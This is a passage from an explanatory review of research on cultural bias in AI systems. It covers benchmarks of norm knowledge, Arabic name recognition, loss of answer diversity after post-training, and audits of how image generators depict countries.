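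The researchers gave each model one of three levels of help: the country alone, the country with a general value such as appreciation for the host's effort, or the exact rule. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it wrote the stories, which were based on the Cultural Atlas, an Australian guide to customs around the world.

| Information supplied | Best models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 51–56% | not reported separately |
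| Country and general value | 59–63% | 91.6% |
| Exact rule | 87.6% (GPT-4), 81.8% (Mistral) | 95.6% |

The 91.6 percent comes from just 36 stories, which people from India, China and South Korea judged for their own countries. Performance also became more uneven as models grew larger or their post-training improved, because they gained more on stories from English-speaking countries than on stories from African and Islamic countries.

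The test's scoring of some stories probably makes models look worse than they are. About a third of the stories neither follow nor break the rule in question, and the correct answer for these is "neutral". In a Mexican example, the rule is that guests may compliment food they don't like, and the story is about Alex sharing lunch with an unexpected visitor. Many people would call that acceptable, but the test counts "yes" as wrong. A model given only the country's name has no way to determine which rule the story is supposed to be unrelated to. Even when given the rule, the best models got only 42 percent of the neutral stories right, while people got 98 percent. This is a real weakness, but it may reflect a tendency to judge behavior acceptable rather than a lack of information about customs.

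Newer models seem to do better. Tiny Aya Global, the small model in Sahu and colleagues' 2026 experiments, started at 70.8 on NormAd, well above the score of any 2024 model given only the country. However, the two studies may have supplied different information or scored answers differently.

### Filling a blank in an Arabic sentence

The questions in BLEnD, CulturalBench and NormAd specify a country, so they measure a model's knowledge but not what it writes when no country is specified. CAMeL, a test introduced in *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2023), comes closer to ordinary writing. It has 250 Arabic sentences adapted from posts on Twitter, each with a blank that only an Arab name, food or place would suit. In one, the writer has cooked an Arab lunch, and the blank is for the name of the dish. The test also has a list of 20,249 names, foods, places and other items, each marked as Arab or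 Western.

Researchers put an Arab item and a Western one into the same blank and compare the probabilities the model gives them. The bias score is

bias score = comparisons in which the Western item is more probable / all comparisons.

A model that always prefers the fitting Arab item scores 0 percent, and one that ignores the context and has no preference scores about 50 percent. The original study found that models strongly favoured Western items even in Arabic. They were also better at recognising Western items than Arab ones in Arabic text.

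Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, extended the list to 58,086 items, added longer sentences and translated everything into English. The bias score was lower in English in nearly all cases, although food and drink remained a problem in both languages. If the models' only problem were knowing too little about Arab culture, their scores should have been about the same in both languages. Naous and Xu also asked models to pick out the item in a passage. The table shows how often Meta's Llama 3.3-70B succeeded.

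| Type of item | Arabic text, Arab items | Arabic text, Western items | English text, Arab items | English text, Western items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Sports clubs | 68.6% | 79.0% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| Food | 84.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% |
| Authors | 92.6% | 90.3% | 99.0% | 99.2% |

The model recognised Arab places and women's names almost perfectly in English but much less often in Arabic, even though people write about them most in Arabic.

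### Why more Arabic text may not remove the bias

To find out why, Naous and Xu counted how often each item appears in mC4, a public corpus drawn from Common Crawl. The corpora behind most of the models they tested are not public. Models did poorly on some items that appear fewer than ten times and best on items that appear roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times. But accuracy fell for items that appear more than a million times, and it fell much more in Arabic than in English.

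Many of these very frequent items are also ordinary Arabic words. *Makloube* is a popular dish, but the word also means "flipped". In English text it can only mean the dish. Western names such as "lasagna" seldom cause this ambiguity in Arabic, because writers spell them by sound and the result usually has no other meaning.

Naous and Xu tested this explanation on the 100 most frequent place names in each Arab country, using a dictionary to find the names that have other meanings. Most models recognised close to 90 percent of the unambiguous names, but even the largest barely reached 70 percent on the ambiguous ones. Accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent in countries where many place names are ordinary words. It was highest in the Comoros, where most names come from Comorian.

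Other languages that use the Arabic script also cause confusion. For example, the name of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane looks like the Persian word for "weight". Models did worse on Arab places and foods whose names appeared more often in Persian, Urdu, Kurdish, Pashto and Tajik text. Making a corpus more diverse by adding languages could therefore make some Arab names harder to recognise.

The last cause is the way software splits text into tokens before training. Common methods merge letters that often occur together, so a frequent word becomes a single token while a rare one stays in several pieces. *Makloube* the dish and *makloube* meaning "flipped" then become the same token, and the model can tell them apart only from the surrounding words. Models did worst on names that were a single token, especially ambiguous ones. Models with very large Arabic vocabularies also did worse on single-token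 names than models with medium-sized vocabularies. The problem was clearest in ARBERT, a model trained only on Arabic.

These results don't show that writing more about an Arab town would make models worse at recognising it. The counts include every use of the word, and most uses of a very frequent word don't refer to the town. More Arabic text with the same mix of meanings would leave the ambiguity in place. Larger models did better on both ambiguous and unambiguous names, so some of the difficulty may disappear with scale. Naous and Xu compared existing models and did not train new ones with different corpora or vocabularies, so the link to vocabulary size in particular could have other causes.

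Their explanation also fits recognition better than preference. A model that doesn't recognise *makloube* as a dish will rarely fill a blank with it, but ambiguity in Arabic cannot explain why models also struggled with food and drink in English. Each culture's share of the corpus may matter more there. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, had the language model OLMo-7B write about food and clothing in 110 cultures and traced the results to its pretraining data. The model produced more items it had memorised as belonging to a culture when that culture was common in the data, and it produced none for some rare cultures. Items that appeared extremely often in the data turned up whichever culture the prompt named. Adding more text in the same proportions would help with the missing items but probably not with those that turn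 up for every culture.

### The anthropologists' objection

Some critics think better questions of the same kind would not be enough. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 tests, including BLEnD, CulturalBench and NormAd. They sorted the tests into the same four categories as Sahu and colleagues and found that most of the prominent ones treat culture as a set of facts or survey answers. They argue that anthropologists study culture as something people do, dispute and change. A guest who leaves food on the plate may be following a custom, joking about it or showing that she is not hungry, and a question that names only the country doesn't give enough information to tell which.

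Their specific complaints are about how researchers build the tests. Many researchers take material from websites whose users are mostly Western, urban and male, or treat a country as one culture. Others treat a few people as representative of a whole group, or reduce moral judgement to a scale or a yes-or-no answer. Taking the majority vote then hides disagreement, and the questions leave out the history or relationships that would give them meaning.

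The evidence above supports several of these points. BLEnD's split votes and CulturalBench's discarded questions show how much disagreement a single answer key can hide, and the Mexican story shows how a three-way label can oversimplify an act of hospitality. The complaint about websites applies less to BLEnD, whose questions and answers came from people the researchers recruited. AlKhamissi and colleagues also criticise BLEnD, but not CulturalBench or NormAd, for treating countries as cultures, although all three organise their answers mainly by country. BLEnD at least separates West Java from the rest of Indonesia and Assam from the rest of India.

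They recommend that social scientists help lead such projects from the start, and that members of a community help decide what to test. Researchers would watch how a model handles a longer exchange in which norms conflict, instead of asking it for a single fact. The people who label answers would explain their reasons, and the test would record where they disagreed and allow more than one valid answer. Researchers would also compare how people use an idea such as kinship in religious, legal and everyday contexts, within one country and across borders.

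Tests like these would cost more and be harder to compare across countries. BLEnD can compare Ethiopia with Spain because it uses the same 500 questions for both, whereas tests that each community designed for itself would not share a common set of questions. AlKhamissi and colleagues did not test any models, so it is unknown whether a model that does well on BLEnD would also do well in the kind of exchange they describe.

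## Comparing models before and after post-training

A model may learn about many cultures in pretraining and still give nearly every user the same answer after post-training turns it into an assistant. Tests of the finished model alone cannot separate the effects of the two stages. When a developer also publishes the base model, researchers can ask both versions the same questions and compare how varied the answers are.

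### How a majority grows

Suppose a corpus describes weddings in four countries, in the proportions below. A base model that imitates the corpus closely will set its wedding stories in those countries in about the same proportions. Anything that makes the model favour likely answers will change those proportions. A simple way to approximate the effect is to square each share and rescale the results to add up to 100 percent.

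| Country | Share in the data | Share squared | Share of the model's stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.16 | 53% |
| B | 30% | 0.09 | 30% |
| C | 20% | 0.04 | 13% |
| D | 10% | 0.01 | 3% |

Researchers call this sharpening. Squaring the shares a second time would give country A 72 percent of the stories and country D 0.3 percent. Developers can sharpen a finished model's output by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. Reducing the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities, as in the table.

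Post-training can have a similar effect on the probabilities themselves. *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists sharpening among the proposed causes of narrow answers, along with typicality bias in the ratings. If raters slightly prefer text that sounds familiar, training on their ratings will favour the most familiar answer.

A common measure of how evenly answers are spread is normalised entropy,

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ) / ln n,

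where each p is the share of answers that name one country and n is the number of countries. It is 1 when all the shares are equal and 0 when every answer names the same country. In the example it falls from 0.92 to 0.78, although the model still mentions all four countries.

### Which country a model chooses

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, measured the cultural default directly. They used GPT-5.1 to draft 1,320 questions on 66 subjects, from folklore to labour, removed any references to places, and translated the questions into 23 more languages. A typical prompt asked what values shape family life "in region/place" and told the model to be brief and choose the place itself. Another model then listed up to five places that each answer referred to. The researchers checked its lists for 264 answers, all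 in English, Spanish, Catalan or Basque, and found 98 percent correct.

The study covered eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. The models usually chose a country where the prompt's language is official. The rate ranged from 43 percent for Cohere's Command-R to 78 percent for GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the averages for six of the languages.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Chose a country where the language is official | Different countries named per model |
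|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.8% | 31% | 157 |
| Japanese | 5.2% | 59% | 114 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 66% | 136 |
| Hindi | 0.19% | 70% | 56 |
| Swahili | 0.010% | 78% | 89 |
| Hausa | 0.003% | 51% | 49 |

Among the other countries, Japan was mentioned most often. Across all models, it was named about 13,300 times in languages other than Japanese, compared with 9,500 times for the United States in languages other than English and 3,900 for India in languages not official there. Even in English, the models named Japan more often than the United States (2,893 times against 2,028). Japan led on most subjects but not on politics, history, geography or the economy. The study does not establish why. Surveys consistently find that models' default values are closest to Western ones, so a model can evidently express Western values and still choose Japan as its example of a culture.

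The choice of country did not simply follow the data, either. In Spanish, Mexico accounted for 41 percent of references to Spanish-speaking countries, although the audit by Sahu and colleagues found much more cultural content about Spain than about Mexico. But most of the eight models' corpora are not public, so their proportions may differ from those in the audit.

Models tended to name more countries in languages with more text on the web. The rank correlation between a language's share of Common Crawl and the number of countries named was 0.84, where 1 would mean that both rank the languages in the same order. This appears to support the case for more data, but a short list of countries isn't always a fault, since someone who asks about food in Hausa probably wants to hear about Nigeria or Niger. The models also gave no identifiable place for 31 percent of the questions in Hausa, which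 left fewer chances to name a country. They named more countries in Swahili than in Hindi, even though Swahili has about a twentieth as much text.

### The same questions before and after

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues then compared base models with their post-trained versions, in English only. Because the developer of the OLMo models publishes every stage, they could also test those models after supervised fine-tuning but before the later steps. Each cell in the table gives the number of countries named, followed by normalised entropy.

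| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 102 / 0.84 | 151 / 0.63 | 158 / 0.64 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 88 / 0.77 | 151 / 0.65 | 161 / 0.71 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 114 / 0.74 | 145 / 0.66 | 124 / 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 117 / 0.79 | not available | 174 / 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 147 / 0.71 | not available | 150 / 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95 / 0.70 | not available | 136 / 0.71 |

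After fine-tuning, OLMo-2-7B named 49 more countries, but its references were less evenly spread because mentions of the United States rose from 97 to 520. Most models changed in the same direction, though Gemma-2-9B did not. OLMo-2-32B regained about half of its lost evenness in the later steps.

Normalised entropy exaggerates some of these losses. Dividing entropy by ln n lowers the score of a model that adds many rarely named countries, even if it names the common ones no more often than before. Calculating how many equally common countries would give the same undivided entropy removes this effect. Assuming n is the number of countries each model named, OLMo-2-7B fell from 49 to 24 on this measure, a real loss of variety. But OLMo-2-32B rose from 31 to 37 by the end of post-training, and Gemma-2-27B rose from 29 to 40 even though its normalised entropy fell from 0.77 to 0.73.

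The models also didn't all move towards the same countries. Across the eight pairs of base and final models from Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba, average references to Japan rose from 148 to 341, while those to the United States rose from 299 to 343. But all three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 named the United States less often after post-training and China much more often (from 32 to 310 times in the smallest), although the paper describes a shift towards Japan and the United States even in models developed outside the West. Post-training can evidently strengthen a model's tendency to default to its developer's own country, as well as to foreign ones.

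The two kinds of model also received different prompts, which could explain some of the change. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers showed them four sample questions with answers, two of which named a country. They discarded any answer that repeated one of those countries. On average, the eight base models gave no usable answer to 243 of the 1,320 questions, compared with 13 for the final versions. To test the prompt's effect, the researchers gave three final OLMo models the base models' prompt. The preference for Japan and the United States largely remained, but the prompt affected the smaller models more than the largest one.

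### At which step variety disappears

Other research found a similar loss of variety in whole answers, not just in the choice of country. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through three kinds of post-training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows each step's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

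| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Training on preferences | Training on rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (rewards only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The fine-tuning examples for Think came from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The developers made Instruct by training the fine-tuned Think model on examples from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40 percent of the lost variety. The content of the fine-tuning data therefore seems to matter, although the extra training may also have had an effect regardless of content. The reliance on two models might also help explain why Olmo 3 named Japan so often, though nobody has tested this. Newer models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, the Chinese developers of those two models, named Japan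 two to four times as often as the United States, and Think's references to Japan rose from 35 to 453 after fine-tuning.

The Think model lost 78 percent of the variety in its answers to PRISM dataset prompts about values and contested subjects. Its answers still often contradicted one another, so Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether it had kept a range of views or was inconsistent.

Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping because it came from wrong answers. An AI judge also preferred the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. Other research has also had mixed results. The review *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) cites a study in which models trained on preferences wrote a wider range of working programs than base models, mainly because more of their programs worked.

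Making models larger may not make their answers more varied after post-training. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), larger base models gave more varied answers than smaller ones, but larger post-trained models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. The more closely a model fitted its post-training examples, the less its answers varied. A larger model may learn more from a diverse corpus but also imitate a narrow set of examples more exactly.

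Post-trained models may still contain information about the variety their answers have lost. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that these models can state what share of a population would give each answer, but their own answers do not match those shares when they are asked for one answer at a time.

### Whose views post-training favours

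An early comparison, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), tested nine models built on Llama 2 and Mistral with 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. All the post-training methods brought models closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but none favoured American opinion over opinion in Brazil, Germany or Australia.

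The researchers also had the models guess a secret word from transcripts of a game played in English by Americans, Indians and Nigerians. Before post-training, accuracy was about 5 percent for Llama and 8 percent for Mistral, and it differed by about 1 point between dialects. Fine-tuning one version of Mistral raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. The largest gap between dialects in any model was 17.1 points. The base models were so poor at the game that a large gap was hardly possible, but post-training helped American speakers most.

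Post-training also had an unintended benefit for Tülu, one of the Llama-based models. Its fine-tuning data was meant to be in English, but about 13 percent of it was in other languages, and the model got better at answering questions in most of the nine languages tested. It got worse in Bengali, which had only 71 examples. This is evidence that varied data helps, at least with language skill, but the variety was in the fine-tuning data rather than the pretraining corpus.

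A bias in the scores used to train a model doesn't necessarily pass to the model. Ryan and colleagues found that a reward model, which scores answers during training, gave a higher score to "I am from" followed by an English-speaking Western country than to the same words followed by a country in Africa or the Middle East. On questions from Reddit about countries, it rated 99.4 percent of the other countries more negatively than the United States on average. The language model trained with those scores did not appear to pick up this bias.

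In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason for the limited effect of ratings. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on two datasets and tested them throughout training with 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with OpenAI models, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, the share of neutral answers hardly changed and that of supportive ones rose by 15 points. Later training on preferences usually had little effect on the models' values, because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets express nearly the same values. Preference training on a dataset built so that the two answers disagreed did change the model's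 values.

*Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026), a short workshop paper, also proposes that both stages shape values. It reports that Western models put autonomy first and Chinese models put harmony first, and it attributes the difference to "cultural imprinting" in pretraining and then in human feedback. This is plausible, but Western and Chinese models differ at both stages, so comparing them does not show how much each stage contributes. The result also contrasts with Nguyen and Ahmad's finding that the Chinese Qwen2.5 models lean towards self-expression.

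### Similar answers from different models

If different companies' assistants had different defaults, users could get variety by switching between them. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' answers differ, using open-ended requests from real conversations. Each model answered each of 100 requests 50 times. The answers were then converted into lists of numbers and compared, with 1 as the maximum similarity. For 79 percent of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between one model's answers was above 0.8. Averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

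In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues reported that when 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. But answers to the same request can have high similarity scores even when they express different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), such pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, about 61 percent of all pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a method designed to increase variety, so this baseline doesn't explain all of the similarity.

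In the original study's data, 90 percent of the answers from 43 models compared time to a river and about 3 percent compared it to weaving, so the answers varied less than two groups would suggest. However, neither team had a comparable set of human answers, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that asking for originality reduced the share of the most common idea but did not reliably increase the number of different ideas.

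*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on values. The team, mostly from Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of several everyday requests, participants chose the best of four replies. Three replies expressed different values. For someone dealing with a loss, for example, they might offer religious comfort, secular advice or a mixture of the two. The fourth was an ordinary reply from Llama 3.3.

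People in every country differed widely in the values they preferred. In English, 21 models gave almost only secular and self-expressive answers, and their range covered only 41 percent of people's preferences. Some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi. The main analysis left out cases where someone chose the ordinary Llama reply, so it may underestimate how many people are content with what models already write.

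This sameness limits what raters can teach a model. Developers usually collect ratings by generating up to four answers and asking people to choose among them. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues generated sets of four answers this way, on average only 15 percent of the sets contained an answer that expressed traditional values. A rater in India who would have preferred such an answer usually had none to choose, so recruiting raters from more countries would not solve the problem by itself.

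Asking a model to write four answers that represented diverse values helped a good deal, and 60 percent of the resulting sets included a traditional answer. The models could already write traditional answers but seldom did so by default. Training on ratings of these more varied sets worked better than training on ratings of answers from 21 different models. The researchers used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries.

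### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Developers can also try to correct a model's values after pretraining by fine-tuning it on what people in different countries believe. In *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026), researchers did this with six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. They used about 24,000 training examples based on World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan, China and the United States. They then described other respondents to each model by country, age, sex, education and other traits, and asked it to answer 31 questions as each person would.

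For questions with ordered options, they measured the similarity of two answers as

similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (k − 1),

where a and b are the positions of the answers on the scale and k is the number of options. For other questions, the similarity was 1 if the answers matched and 0 if they did not. The alignment score is the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the real people. The diversity score is the average difference between the model's answers for people from different countries. Both run from 0 to 100.

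Fine-tuning raised alignment in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but diversity fell sharply. The table shows the results before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Diversity score | Different options used per question | Chose the most common human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 2.48 → 1.07 | 41% → 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 2.06 → 1.51 | 41% → 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 2.31 → 1.65 | 42% → 57% |
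| Mistral-7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 2.64 → 1.19 | 40% → 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 2.66 → 1.06 | 41% → 56% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 2.39 → 1.42 | 39% → 52% |
| People | 37.9 | 3.61 | 50% |

When a model cannot tell which people will give the minority answer, it can raise its alignment score by always giving the majority answer, which makes its responses less varied. If 60 percent of people answer yes and 40 percent answer no, a model that answers in the same proportions will agree with a randomly chosen person 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always answers yes will agree 60 percent of the time.

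The fine-tuned models sometimes collapsed onto an answer that most people did not choose. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 53.8 percent of respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models chose "do not trust very much" for everyone. Always choosing "trust somewhat" would have brought the models closer to people's answers on average.

The testing method probably exaggerated the loss. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so each model gave only its most likely answer. A model that had learned the 60–40 split perfectly would still have answered yes every time. But the original models distinguished between people from different countries much more often when tested the same way, so the setting cannot explain the whole change.

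The researchers also repeated the training without the American and Australian respondents. Diversity stayed low, so the low diversity did not depend on answers from those two countries. The researchers warn that fine-tuning can harm groups that models already represent poorly, citing the group of Nigerians whose answers the models matched worst. With the full training data, however, alignment with this group rose for three of the six models, though it fell from 51.5 to 37.6 for Qwen2.5. It fell for all six only when the Americans and Australians were left out.

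These results suggest that adding cultural data late in training can bring a model's answers closer to a population's while making them less varied. But the training data was small and consisted only of multiple-choice answers. Stories, conversations, recipes or ratings of deliberately varied answers might have a different effect. The effect may also depend on the model. *Beyond Training for Cultural Awareness* (Masoud, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the features of fine-tuning data associated with better cultural scores differed between models.

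## Audits of image generators

Auditors use prompts that name no country, such as "a wedding", to measure which culture an image generator depicts by default, and prompts that name a country to measure how it portrays that country's culture. The models in the training experiments described earlier could not generate images, so audits are the main evidence about the pictures users get.

Many auditors ask people from a country to rate the pictures. That is slow and expensive, so others use software. A classifier can label the people or objects in a picture, and a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, can answer questions about it. Software can also turn pictures into lists of numbers, as CLIP does, and compare two lists x and y with

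similarity = (x · y) / (|x| |y|),

where |x| and |y| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. The result is 1 when both point in the same direction and lower the more they differ. A widely used measure called CLIPScore applies this formula to a picture and its prompt.

*Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models* (2024) compares about 29,000 GeoDE photographs of 27 objects in six regions with generated pictures of the same objects in the same regions. It scores realism and variety separately. Precision, the realism score, is the share of generated pictures that are close to real ones. Coverage, the variety score, is the share of real photographs that are close to a generated one, so it falls when a model draws an object the same way every time.

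### Early audits

In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (2023), Basu, Babu and Pruthi asked 540 people in 27 countries to rate, from 1 to 5, how well pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and the open model Stable Diffusion reflected their own surroundings. The pictures showed ten common things, including houses, weddings and kitchens. Half the pictures came from prompts that named the participant's country, and the rest came from prompts that named no country.

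| Participants' country | No country in the prompt | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 |
| Mexico | 2.59 | 3.83 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 |
| Average of 27 countries | 2.39 | 3.49 |

Americans found the default pictures much more familiar than Japanese participants did, but the two groups' scores were nearly equal once the prompt named the participants' country. The generators had evidently learned a good deal about Japan that did not appear in their default pictures. Similarly, GPT-4o's answers resembled Jordanians' answers only after the prompt named Jordan. Naming the country raised scores by 1.44 points for DALL-E 2 and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion. However, the prompts asked for a "typical" house or wedding, which invites the most recognisable version, and participants rated each picture separately, so a generator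 could score well by drawing that version every time.

Default scores rose with a country's population (a correlation of 0.64) but not with its income per person (−0.03). Basu and colleagues suggest that populous countries may supply more of the training images, which would support the case for more varied data. But they approached people in 88 countries and got enough responses in only 27, most of them fairly rich. South Africa was the only African country of the 27.

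*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2023) reported that ordinary prompts about traits, jobs or objects produced stereotypes whether or not they mentioned anyone's identity. The stereotypes persisted when users asked for images that contradicted them and when developers added safeguards. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old.

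### What local raters found missing

In *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) tested newer generators on social customs in ten countries. They took statements about each country from the Cultural Atlas, the guide that NormAd also used, and had GPT-4o turn them into short scenes. After local people checked the scenes, 983 prompts remained. Four generators produced 3,637 pictures, and three people from the relevant country rated each one.

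The raters distinguished between what a prompt stated and what it implied. For example, a prompt about a couple exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding explicitly requires a bride and groom. It also implies a sacred fire and a priest, which some images lacked.

Raters gave images less than full marks for matching the prompt 44 percent of the time. In half of those cases they reported problems only with details the prompt stated, in 31 percent only with details it implied, and in 18 percent with both. So in about 22 percent of all ratings, raters reported a missing or wrong cultural detail that the prompt had left unstated. Many of the other lower marks may reflect ordinary failures to follow a prompt, which have little to do with culture.

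The complaints also differed by country. Raters in Japan and Iran mostly objected to implied details such as rituals, clothing and setting, while about two-thirds of the comments from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil concerned stated details. Pictures of Asian countries often relied on stereotypes, while raters in Europe and South America struggled to find anything in the pictures specific to their country.

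OpenAI's GPT-Image matched its prompts best, with an average of 0.85 out of 1, and the open model Flux did worst, with 0.63. Raters marked 10 to 16 percent of each generator's pictures as stereotypical. These percentages may be too low, because raters saw only one picture per generator for each prompt and so could not notice repetition across pictures.

Image generators make more basic errors with rarer items. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested 300 items from 64 countries, with 50 each in food, art, fashion, architecture, celebrations and people. One was banku, a Ghanaian dumpling. A prompt with only the name produced a picture of a bank, and adding "Ghana" produced a picture of a man. A dumpling appeared only after the prompt explained that banku is one, and a Ghanaian rater said it looked like a generic dumpling.

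Three people from each country rated pictures from three of the generators. They scored each picture from 1 to 5 on how likely they would be to find such a thing in their country, and again on how closely the picture resembled real photographs.

| Generator | Likely to be found in the country | Resembles real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.72 | 2.09 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 2.81 | 2.16 |
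| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.99 | 2.40 |

According to Rege and colleagues, the two newer generators learned from orders of magnitude more data than Stable Diffusion 1.5. In general comparisons where users pick the better of two images, version 3.5 would beat version 1.5 about 93 percent of the time, yet its advantage in cultural representativeness was only about a quarter of a point. The versions also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale. It does show that a generator can improve greatly in general quality while improving little on uncommon cultural material.

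### Which country the default resembles

*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) measured the default without human ratings. It gave five open generators prompts about 36 subjects, from staple foods to brides and grooms. The prompts named China, India, Kenya, South Korea, Nigeria, the United States or no country, and specified a traditional version, a modern one or neither. The researchers used CLIP to cluster each generator's pictures and compared how each country's pictures were distributed among the clusters.

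Pictures from prompts that named no country were most similar to the American ones, with a score of 0.892. That is about as similar as Chinese pictures were to South Korean ones (0.888), and slightly more similar than Kenyan pictures were to Nigerian ones (0.864). Both the default and the American pictures also leaned modern in all five generators, while pictures for other countries showed no consistent lean. The comparison included no European country, so the default could be generically Western rather than specifically American.

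The study then tested whether users could correct a picture by editing it. An editing model received the same instruction five times in a row, such as to make the picture represent traditional clothing in Nigeria. CLIPScore stayed level or rose slightly, but ratings by people from the country in question fell sharply. Those ratings averaged cultural accuracy with image quality, so some of the fall may reflect visual damage from repeated editing.

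In other edits, the models had to turn a scene from one country into a scene from another. They often changed the colours or added generic props but left clothing, buildings and signs mostly unchanged. They kept scenes photographic when the target country was the United States, but commonly turned them into drawings or paintings for other countries.

### Whether software agrees with people

If automatic scores matched local people's judgements, developers could audit every country cheaply. The table shows some of the closest matches between the two in the three 2025 studies, measured by rank correlation or by how often they made the same choice.

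| Study | What people judged | Agreement with the automatic score |
|---|---|---|
| Nayak and colleagues | Match with stated and implied details | 0.31 (people with one another: 0.38) |
| Nayak and colleagues | Overall score | 0.31 (people with one another: 0.42) |
| Rege and colleagues | Resemblance to real photographs | 0.52 |
| Rege and colleagues | Likely to be found in the country | 0.28 |
| *Exposing Blindspots* | Best of four pictures | Same choice 73.8% of the time |
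| *Exposing Blindspots* | Worst of four pictures | Same choice 83.7% of the time |

The correlations of 0.31 between automatic and human scores are less poor than they seem, because people did not agree much with one another either. But the best automatic judge that explained its scores often gave different reasons than people did, and other AI models rated the overlap in reasons at 2.19 out of 5. CLIPScore consistently performed poorly.

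The high agreement in *Exposing Blindspots* came from a measure that looks up Wikipedia text on the subject, writes yes-or-no questions from it and has a vision-language model answer them about the picture. Its task was fairly easy, because the four pictures were an original and versions edited one, three and five times, and people tended to prefer the original. Software that only detected how much a picture had been edited might have done nearly as well.

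Rege and colleagues proposed a score that needs no real photographs. It compares the picture a generator makes from an item's name with the one it makes from the item's category:

score = similarity(picture of "pierogi", picture of "dumpling").

Pierogi scored 0.83 and banku 0.49, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the generator has learned pierogi well and banku poorly. But an item can also score highly just because it looks like the generator's default dumpling, so the score may penalise dishes for differing from that default.

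Automatic evaluators can also share training data with the image generators they score. Versions of Stable Diffusion scored especially well when the evaluator was a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, a web dataset also used to train the generators. Rege and colleagues suspect that this overlap inflated the scores. An evaluator trained on the same unbalanced images may also fail to detect what those images lack.

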